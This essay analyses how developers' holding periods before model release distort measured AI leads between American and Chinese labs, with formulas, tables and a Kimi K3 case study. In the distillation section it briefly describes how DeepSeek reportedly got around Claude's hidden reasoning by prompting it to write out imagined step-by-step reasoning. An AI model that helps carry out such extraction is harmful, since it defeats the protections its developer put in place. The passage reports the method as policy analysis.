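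In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give its AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* says the order builds on such arrangements and adds classified evaluation by national security agencies. A former official told CyberScoop that earlier tests had involved a lot of "hand holding" from the companies, and that the government now felt ready to test a model alone.

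A wait that only the leading developer adds shortens its measured lead by the length of the wait. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of a Chinese one and both normally hold their models for the same time. If only the American developer adds a 30-day wait, the measured lead falls to seven months, while the true lead stays at eight. A 14-day wait would have left the measured lead at seven and a half months, and the draft's 90 days would have cut it to five. The measured score gap shrinks too, because the public doesn't yet see the progress the leader makes during the wait, which is about 1.2 points in 30 days at 14 ECI points a year.

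This review should add at most 30 days to a release, and often less. A company that already gives outsiders access to a finished model for 28 days, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5, could run the government's tests at the same time and delay the release by only two more days. The added delay would be 23 days if the company allows outsiders only seven, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days, though, because that period ends when the model is released to partners. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order envisages a narrow release to partners after the government gets access, with no immediate general release. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the general release. If that took 63 days, as it did between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the two stages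 would take 93 days in total, slightly longer than the whole review in the rejected draft.

### Who has to wait

According to WilmerHale, developers that take part keep control over when they release their models, but events in June suggest that this control has limits. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in mid-June to make Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners that officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

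GPT-5.6 Sol came out around 9 July, a week before Kimi K3. If that was its general release, the partner stage added roughly one to two weeks to OpenAI's holding period. The order against Anthropic differs because Fable 5 had already been public since 9 June. A lead counted from the first public release doesn't change when a model is withdrawn. But a researcher who identifies the best available model on each day has to decide whether to count Fable 5 while nobody can use it.

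Chinese developers have not taken part. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for the voluntary 30-day review. But K3 launched in mid-July, before the framework was finished, so its launch is weak evidence of how the framework affects followers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline.

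The government's voluntary testing scheme covered only closed models when it was ready. 高 reports that, according to two people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August, the government would not test open-weight models for now. A model like K3 would therefore be exempt even if an American company had made it. The resulting error in measured leads depends more on whether a model is open or closed than on which country it comes from. Measured by release dates, an open-weight model from Meta also gains up to a month on OpenAI, and this matters more inside the United States, where the true leads are shorter.

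Outsiders will find it hard to correct for these delays. The threshold is secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had still not published the framework. Unless a company discloses that its model was reviewed, outsiders cannot tell a 30-day government test from 30 days of ordinary preparation.

### Rules that require a wait and rules that require a report

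Most American law on frontier models requires companies to publish or report information. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These deadlines apply only after an incident, so they don't delay a release.

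SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it comes out. An unfinished report can delay a release, but a company can write it during testing. The state laws could apply to Chinese companies too, but thezvi presumes that Moonshot will not comply in practice and that California will do nothing about it for now. If so, the laws cause a short delay for US companies only, probably of days.

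The commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made at the White House in September also do not restrict when companies release models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. An auditor can examine how a company works without delaying the release of any particular model.

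The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Independent organisations would evaluate the models. The article adds that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which supports Ji's view of how voluntary that approach is.

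A licensing requirement is harder to correct for in measured leads than a 30-day review. The review has a maximum length, which limits the error it can cause. The wait for a licence could last weeks or many months, and a refused model might never be released. Competition would not limit the error either, because every American company would need the same approval.

Two other bills would have different effects. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them, even internally, and would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Such limits would slow the research itself, so both the true lead and the measured one would shrink. None of the three bills is law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

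### What Chinese rules require

WilmerHale calls the American framework much less prescriptive than China's rules. Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. For the assessment, a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The risks mostly concern what the model says, such as forbidden political content or discrimination, whereas the NSA's classified tests check whether a model can attack computers.

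The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop models without offering one. On that wording, a company needs the assessment to run a public chatbot but not to publish the same model's weights for download. A Chinese company that wanted to release a model quickly could publish the weights first and open its chatbot after completing the assessment.

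Moonshot and Z.ai have done the opposite. Kimi K3 went live in Moonshot's own app 11 days before the weights came out, so the assessment evidently did not delay the service longer than it delayed the weights, though it may have delayed both. DeepSeek released V3 to the public less than four weeks after training, which suggests that any such delay can be short.

If the Chinese assessment added a month to a follower's holding period, the measured American lead would be a month too long. That error would cancel the one caused by a 30-day American review. Anyone who corrects only for American testing assumes that the Chinese rules add no delay, and there is little evidence for that.

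### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced four kinds of delay, which affect the lead in different ways. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The fourth is the pretraining delay of at least six weeks.

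| Measure | Anthropic's holding period | Anthropic's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release | Longer | Unchanged, if staff can use the finished models |
| Limits on internal use of one model | Unchanged by the limits alone | Shorter, if the limits slow research |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Unchanged | Shorter |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Unchanged | Shorter |

Only the pause on general release is a release hold, so it is the only measure that calls for a correction to the measured lead. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the passage that StanislavKrym quotes from the essay says that they delay the pretraining of the next one. Treating the six weeks as a release hold and adding them back to the measured lead would overstate Anthropic's true lead.

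The 14-day wait could reduce Anthropic's true lead more than the pretraining delay, which the AI Futures Project expects to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland estimates that keeping up the wait for every model, while AI increasingly speeds up AI research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A comment under StanislavKrym's post mentions another disadvantage, that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

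The 14-day wait may not affect release dates. If Anthropic holds a model for a month before release anyway, the wait fits within that month. If it released the model immediately, customers could use it for their own AI research two weeks before Anthropic's researchers could.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The June order against Anthropic illustrates the usual argument for testing open-weight models longer. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline because the model ran on servers the company controlled. Had it published the weights, copies would have stayed in use whatever the government ordered. A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model within hours but cannot undo one in published weights, so it seems reasonable to spend longer looking for mistakes before publishing.

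But longer testing is only useful if a bad result can change the decision. Much of the work on a closed model goes into safeguards, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. An open-weight developer can use test results to decide whether to publish at all, or whether to train a dangerous ability out of the model first. A developer that would publish regardless of the results gains little from another month of tests.

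Open-weight developers also have a reason to think their models need less testing. If an open model is half a year behind, people have already used closed models with similar abilities for months, and there is some evidence of what those abilities make possible. But experience with closed models is a limited guide, because models such as Fable 5 had filters. The first open model at that level would also be the first that criminals could use freely.

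Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have opposed early restrictions on models through an open-weight alliance. They argue that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, according to 高. This argument concerns whether to publish weights and doesn't address how long to test models before release.

Despite the case for longer testing, open-weight models mostly don't get it. The American framework exempts them. thezvi found that Moonshot's technical post on Kimi K3 contained almost nothing about risks, and saw no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking. The clearest exception is Z.ai, which delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks for safety reasons, but even that is shorter than the 30 days the US government may ask for with a closed model.

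thezvi argues that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was viable, which made the company look less far behind than it was. DeepSeek's paper on R1 listed faults that the company had not had time to fix, and it corrected them in a version dated 28 May 2025, four months after the first. If DeepSeek had waited for the corrected version, its measured lag behind o1-preview would have been about eight and a half months instead of 4.3. Part of that wait would have been further training rather than a delay in releasing a finished model, since the May version was a better model.

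### Commercial motives and scarce chips

A long delay before release may have causes other than testing. The company may have been short of chips to serve customers, or may have wanted to keep the model from rivals, who can study its answers and train on them. thezvi thinks Moonshot trained on answers from Claude models, probably including Fable 5.

A developer can have both safety and commercial reasons to withhold a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have far stronger models than they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would also give the company sole use of its best research tool.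 Anthropic's official position, as a spokesperson told Mills, is that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Other commercial pressures push toward earlier release. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety. However, Anthropic's shares rose on news of its delays, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. We can't infer Anthropic's motives from a single day's share price, but the rise weakens the assumption that a pause must cost a company money and must therefore be sincere.

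How a company eventually releases a model is better evidence. If Anthropic had held back Mythos-level ability only because it was short of chips, it would have had no reason to add filters to Fable 5 that turn away paying customers in cybersecurity. The filters suggest that fear of misuse was at least part of the reason. They don't show how much of the 63 days went to building filters and how much to finding capacity. The model was probably also expensive to run, as thezvi puts Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters near the bottom of the plausible range for Mythos.

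A chip shortage is a poor explanation for the delays in releasing Chinese models' weights. Once a developer publishes weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, so a developer short of chips should want to publish early. Kimi K3 was hard to access at launch, yet Moonshot withheld the weights for 11 days. It may have wanted to sell the model without competition from other hosts, or needed time to prepare the software released with it. Z.ai attributed the GLM-5.3 delay to extra safety work, which is plausible because the model had just scored so well at finding security flaws, but the company would also have benefited from two weeks of exclusive sales.

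Only the length of the hold enters the formula, but the reason for the hold can affect the true lead. A company that holds a model back to save chips can use those chips for research, so its true lead may grow while its measured lead shrinks.

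## How changing holding periods create false convergence or divergence

Holding periods change over time. OpenAI may have held GPT-4 for months. Most American models of 2025 probably came out within weeks of completion, but in 2026 the public again waited months for the strongest ones. These changes can make a follower appear to catch up or fall further behind while the true lead stays the same.

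The measured lead equals the true lead plus the follower's holding period minus the leader's. Between one level of capability and a higher one, therefore,

change in measured lead = change in true lead + change in h_B − change in h_A

If a leader always waits six months before release, its measured lead is too short, but the trend in that lead is right. Only a change in the holding period distorts the trend.

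Suppose Alder is always seven months ahead of Birch, and both finish a better model every four months. Birch always holds its models for half a month before release. Alder holds its first model for one month and each later model for a month longer than the one before. The table gives all dates in months.

| Level | Alder finishes | Alder holds for | Alder releases | Birch finishes | Birch releases | Measured lead |
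|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 15 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 19 | 19.5 | 3.5 |

The measured lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5. Alder's releases also come five months apart instead of four, so its research looks slower than Birch's. If the trend continued, Birch would draw level about 14 months later, but this would require Alder to keep lengthening its holding period to 7.5 months. The measured lead would stay at 3.5 months if Alder kept the holding period at four months, and would return to 6.5 if Alder went back to one month, making Birch seem to fall further behind.

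Shorter holding periods can also hide a real catch-up. According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 after 8.5 months, so the measured lead fell by 5.5 months. Suppose OpenAI held GPT-4 for three months before release and GPT-5 for one, and Chinese holding periods did not change. The true lead then fell by 7.5 months, two months more than the measured lead.

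### Score gaps change first

A longer hold affects the score gap well before it affects the time gap. Alder finishes its level 4 model in month 12 and would release it in month 13 with a one-month hold. From month 13, the extra wait makes the public score gap smaller than it would have been. In month 14, Alder's best public model is at level 3 and Birch's is at level 2. If Alder had held every model for one month, its best would be at level 4, and it would lead by two levels instead of one.

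Birch releases its level 3 model in month 15.5, and Alder releases its level 4 model in month 16. For the two weeks in between, any ranking of the best public models would show a tie, although Alder is still seven months ahead internally. Even by release dates, Birch is 4.5 months behind, because Alder released its level 3 model in month 11.

The hold on level 4 does not shorten the backward-looking gap until Birch matches that level in month 19.5, which is 6.5 months after the hold began to shrink the score gap. This delay always equals the lead outsiders would have measured if the leader had kept its usual schedule, so the further behind the follower is, the later the error appears in the time gap.

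The day-by-day method that Epoch AI uses for open and closed models can react sooner. It measures the gap from the release of the first model that the follower cannot match. During the two-week tie no such model is public, so the measured gap would be zero. Holding back a model today can therefore shorten the gap measured this way, but only if the follower has already matched the leader's best public model.

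The reverse happens when a leader releases several held models together. Suppose Alder holds its level 2 model for one month, then holds level 3 until month 13 and releases it with level 4. Birch's level 2 model comes out in month 11.5 and equals Alder's best released model for six weeks. Alder then moves two levels ahead in a day, which looks like a research breakthrough even though its researchers have kept to their usual pace.

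The distortion in the time gap appears later, when Birch matches levels 3 and 4, which Alder released together in month 13. Birch matches level 3 in month 15.5, 2.5 months after that release, and level 4 in month 19.5, 6.5 months after it. Birch seems to fall four months further behind in four months, but Alder's true lead has been seven months throughout.

### DeepSeek R1 and the unreleased o3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier but did not release it until April. The Algorithmic Bridge's *DeepSeek Is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* (2025), written the day after R1 came out, compared R1 with o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. It concluded that the leading closed developers were only about a month ahead.

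R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's ECI, slightly below o1 at 142.7 and above o1-mini at 136.6. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, 4.3 months before R1. R1's lag was therefore 4.3 months if measured from o1-mini, which it had clearly matched, or a month and a half if measured from o1, which it had nearly matched.

The wait for o3 made the score gap look much smaller. R1 was about 3 points behind o1, the best American model the public could use, and almost 8 points behind o3, which scored 147.1. If OpenAI had released o3 when it announced the model in December, and that version was as good as the one Epoch later tested, the public score gap on the day of R1's release would have been more than twice as large. R1 would still have come out 4.3 months after o1-mini.

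Chinese models did not reach o3's level until December 2025 or January 2026, depending on the matching rule. The wait of up to 117 days between o3's announcement and its release could not shorten the measured lead in months until then, and by that time few people would have connected the shorter lead to the wait.

thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, blames the timing as well as DeepSeek's haste, because R1 came out at the peak of DeepSeek's release cycle and the low point of its rivals' cycles. A later post by thezvi puts DeepSeek's overall position at the time at roughly eight months behind, although it had matched some key abilities sooner.

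Fast release makes a follower look closer, but it produces a trend only if the follower used to release more slowly. If Amodei's account of the dates is right, DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after training it, so a quicker release of R1 could have narrowed the measured gap by at most four weeks compared with V3. Chinese developers may have held earlier models longer, but they have not published the dates.

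Whether the gap between American and Chinese models was smallest in January 2025 depends on the index used to measure it. Epoch AI put the smallest gap between 2023 and the end of 2025 at four months, but did not say when it occurred. R1's 4.3 months would fit, but so would an Alibaba model released in July 2025, about four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it slightly outscored. On a different index, Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) found the gap "as narrow now as it has ever been", at under three months, when DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 led the Chinese models and o3 led the American ones.

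There is therefore good evidence of false convergence in the score gap in January 2025, but the evidence for the time gap is weak because OpenAI could have held o1-preview for between nine days and ten months before releasing it. That uncertainty is far larger than any error from DeepSeek's quick release.

### Kimi K3 and a lead of "weeks"

In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

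The figure spread quickly. Shen (2026) used almost the same words in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Chow (2026) wrote more cautiously in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks, and quoted Fedasiuk as saying he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

Axios relied on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. K3 came first there in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618. In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

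The "weeks" are how long these rivals had been public when K3 came out: 7 days for Sol, 37 for Fable 5 and 49 for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave the model 57 on the company's index and called that comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Matching K3 to GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.8 lengthens the lag from seven weeks to twelve.

Other measures put K3 much further behind. scaling01's estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months rests on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which is much closer to the score of the older of K3's two nearest OpenAI equivalents. The fitted trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. The score has a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May data, American models at the low end of that range came out roughly eight months before K3, and those at the high end roughly three months before. Even the shorter gap, about twelve weeks, is longer than Axios' evidence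 suggests.

Two bloggers with long experience of such launches gave similar estimates. Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. thezvi wrote that K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and called the Axios story wrong. He agreed that the gap in time was the smallest so far, but added that more progress now happens in a month than it used to.

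K3 did worst on hard mathematics and cyberattacks. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, it scored about 39%, against nearly 90% for some American models. It was also behind the already seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, after four public closed models had already completed it.

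The two institutes did not convert these results into months, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations did in an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). He took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber, and judged the overall American lead to be six to eight months.

| Measure of K3's lag | Months |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | None; K3 came first |
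| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| The same index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Interconnects, overall judgement | 3 to 5 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| thezvi, overall judgement | At least 4, median 6 |
| McGuire, cyber | About 6 |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 |

Most of this spread comes from the choice of tests, since all the rows compare the same Chinese model with American models that were already public. scaling01 notes that agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

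### Did held-back models cause the apparent catch-up?

scaling01 instead attributed the apparent catch-up to stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back. There was certainly friction over releases that summer. Late in June, after imposing its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration was still debating how to release them, as Axios reported. By the end of July, Froman could state as a known fact that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models to the public.

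The scores fit this explanation too. GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.4 in Epoch's May data, and Fable 5, still the best public model when K3 came out, had about 160 in scaling01's essay. On these figures, the American public frontier rose by less than a point in the twelve weeks before K3, compared with about three points at the usual pace. At that pace, K3 would have been about 7 points behind instead of 4.5. Open models were on average 8 points behind earlier in the year, so the pause in American releases could account for most of the narrowing. The calculation is rough, because the scores come from different fits of the scale and the frontier often stays flat for a few months before it jumps.

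Held-back models can help explain why K3 ranked third in the world and why so many people thought the race was over. They can also explain part of the "weeks" figure for anyone who believed K3 had matched Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days, but selected partners had had access to Mythos Preview, a model of about the same overall ability, for 100 days.

Holding periods cannot explain the ECI time gap, because releasing GPT-6 in July would not have changed the dates of K3's nearest equals, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Stronger American models were already public, so even Epoch's day-by-day method, applied to the plain scores, would have counted from GPT-5.4 Pro and given 4.4 months. If both companies' holding periods were within the ranges estimated earlier for ordinary releases, a measured lead of 5.3 months corresponds to a true lead of about 4.5 to 7.3 months.

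The time gap was slightly smaller for K3 than for Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K2.6. K2.6 came out 6.4 months after GPT-5 Pro, which scored just below it, and 5.0 months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored just above. For K3 the gaps were 5.3 and 4.4 months, a drop of about half a month to a month. This would be false convergence if the American companies had held back their early 2026 models up to a month longer than their late 2025 models. The testers' dates show no sign of this. The interval was 11 days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and 12 days for Opus 4.6 in February. A one-month change is also much smaller than the uncertainty in K3's score.

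If Chinese holding periods stayed the same, American ones would have to have grown by about seven months to shrink the measured lead from eight months to a few weeks. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 began only three weeks before its release, so changes in holding periods alone cannot plausibly have produced the "weeks" figure.

The mistake could still affect policy. Fortune (2026) wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, and that K3's early arrival might lead the US government to loosen its controls to keep American companies ahead. If those controls delayed American releases, they also made K3 look closer to the frontier and so created part of the argument for loosening them.

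### What later estimates found

If held-back models caused the apparent catch-up, the score gap should have widened again once those models came out. If K3 had really cut the lead to weeks, later Chinese models should have stayed weeks behind. The estimates published between late July and early December do not all measure the same thing, so they are only a rough test of these predictions.

| Published in 2026 | What it compares | Estimate |
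|---|---|---|
| Late July | US and China, McGuire's judgement | 6 to 8 months |
| September | Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October | US and China, Bloomberg Intelligence's score gap | About 3% |
| October | US and China, judgement of Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University | 2 to 3 months |
| October | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| November | US and China, a warning about the future | Up to 9 months |

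The October cyber estimate is the most useful for testing the claim that the lead is only weeks. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber scale, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out a month after K3, so if the lead had really collapsed, its score should have reflected that. A test of visual and spatial reasoning in September showed a similar lag of about seven months.

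Both results are for single subjects, and the cyber lag is barely longer than the four to seven months that AISI had measured in July with other methods, so they do not show that the lead grew again after the summer. They are still hard to reconcile with a lead of weeks, and holding periods do not easily explain the discrepancy. Whether Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August or from the date of its own article, closed models had reached that level by mid-April, before the summer's delays.

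By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the performance gap at 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. This was the smallest gap on record, down from 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The same article says that Stanford's AI Index had put the gap at 2.7% in March, lower than Bloomberg's record. A percentage gap depends heavily on which tests the index includes and how close the models are to full marks.

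A 3% score gap may correspond to a lag of many months. K3's ECI score was 2.8% below Fable 5's, yet K3 trailed by about five months. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means nothing by itself, and a small one does not imply a short lag. Bloomberg's figure fell during a period when American companies were reportedly holding models back, which would shrink any score gap based on public models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had appeared on a public ranking by 23 October, two weeks after the China Daily article. If Bloomberg made its comparison before they came out, its record may have been short-lived.

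The same article gives no method for Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months. The estimate is close to the 2.9 months that scaling01 got from trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index, so it may reflect everyday coding and agent work more than mathematics or cyber.

The November estimate is a forecast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not finished training it, and that new American limits on overseas computing could push the launch into 2027. It also reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its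 major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

If these delays happen, most of the resulting divergence will be real. Z.ai cannot hold back a model it has not finished, so a late GLM-5.5 means Z.ai reaches that capability late, and the true and measured leads grow by the same amount. But if Moonshot's release interval doubled from six months to twelve, a day-by-day estimate based on Moonshot's models alone would add three months to its lag even if its internal research kept its old pace. A shortage of computing power would probably slow the research too, adding a real lag to the artificial one.

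### Telling real convergence from false

In a chart of released models, a follower that is speeding up should rise above its own trend line. K3 lay exactly on the Chinese trend line for the ECI, as thezvi pointed out, so the score gap narrowed in July more because American releases paused than because Chinese progress accelerated. Such a pause may mean that the leader's research has slowed, in which case the convergence is real, or that the leader is holding back finished models. The next few releases usually show which explanation is right. Models that were held back improve on their predecessors by several months' worth of progress and return the leader to its old trend line, whereas after a real slowdown the leader stays below it.

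| Sign | Follower speeds up | Leader's research slows | Leader holds models longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's trend line | Gets steeper | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Leader's public trend line | Unchanged | Stays below its old course | Returns to it when the leader releases the held models |
| Score gap | Stays narrow | Stays narrow | Narrows, then widens suddenly |
| Time gap at successive levels | Keeps falling | Keeps falling while the slowdown lasts | Falls by no more than the increase in the hold |
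| Time from outside testing to release | Unchanged | Unchanged | Probably longer |

The leader's trend line also depends on whether it includes models that the public cannot use. In scaling01's estimates, including one restricted model, Mythos Preview, raises Anthropic's pace from 18.1 ECI points a year to 25. Anthropic's lead over Moonshot was growing in both cases, but including the model makes it grow by 11 points a year instead of 4.

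A single new model from a follower is poor evidence of a trend, even when no developer has changed its holding period. As thezvi puts it, Chinese developers look one day further behind every day until they release something, and then they appear to catch up. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing lags on the same scale and at the same point in the cycle, such as the day of each major Chinese release. The lags of K2.6 and K3 on their release days differ by a month at most, a much smaller change than the July 2026 headlines described.

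The delays of 2026 have not yet affected the time gap at the level of Mythos Preview. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot reaches that level on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but 6.5 months after it released Fable 5. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview then, a lead calculated from public releases will be at least two months too short, unless the Chinese developer has also held its model back.

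## When followers learn from the leader's released models

The calculations so far mostly assume that the leader's release dates don't affect when a follower reaches each capability. But once a model is public, rivals can query it, train on its answers and study its behavior. If a follower depends on this, holding a model back also delays the follower, which increases the leader's true lead.

### What a released model can teach a rival

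The most direct method is distillation. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in the original technique, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible output. Companies don't show customers those probabilities, so followers train on the teacher's written answers instead.

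Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful for training a follower's model, so many American developers hide that reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step.

A stronger model can also help train a weaker one by grading its attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever produced the highest-graded attempts. A simple program can grade a sum, but CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that grading the conversion of a large program into another coding language takes a very capable model. The weaker model then learns from its own attempts, without needing to see the stronger model's solution.

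Followers can copy methods as well as answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because one developer's breakthrough persuades others to put serious effort into repeating it. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

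A restricted release blocks distillation and judging, which require access to the model, but an announcement with test results is still enough to show rivals what is possible.

### The copying model

Suppose the leader reaches a capability in month 0 and releases its model after a holding period h_A. The follower would reach the same capability by its own work in month I. Alternatively, it can learn from the leader's model, which takes a copying time d after the release. It gets there by whichever route is faster:

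T_B = min(I, h_A + d)

This date is also the true lead, since the leader finished in month 0. The follower then holds its own model for h_B, so

measured lead = min(I, h_A + d) + h_B − h_A

If copying is faster, the leader's holding period cancels out of the measured lead:

measured lead = d + h_B

true lead = h_A + d

If independent work is faster, the true lead is I and the measured lead is I + h_B − h_A, as in the earlier sections.

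The table assumes a copying time of four months, an independent date of month 8, and a follower that releases its model immediately. All figures are in months.

| Leader's hold | Copying would finish | Independent work would finish | True lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

If the leader holds its model for two months, the follower copies it by month 6, so the measured lead is four months and the true lead is six. If the leader holds it for five months, the follower's own work succeeds in month 8, before copying would have finished in month 9, so the measured lead is three months and the true lead is eight. The longer hold therefore shortens the measured lead by one month while lengthening the true lead by two.

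The routes take equally long when the leader holds its model for I − d, which is four months here. Each extra month of holding up to that point adds a month to the true lead. Holding the model any longer doesn't extend the true lead, but makes it look shorter.

The correction for holding periods still gives the true lead, because it is only arithmetic on dates. For the two-month hold, it gives 4 + 2 − 0 = 6 months. But it no longer shows what would have happened if the leader had released its model sooner. With an immediate release, the true lead would have been four months.

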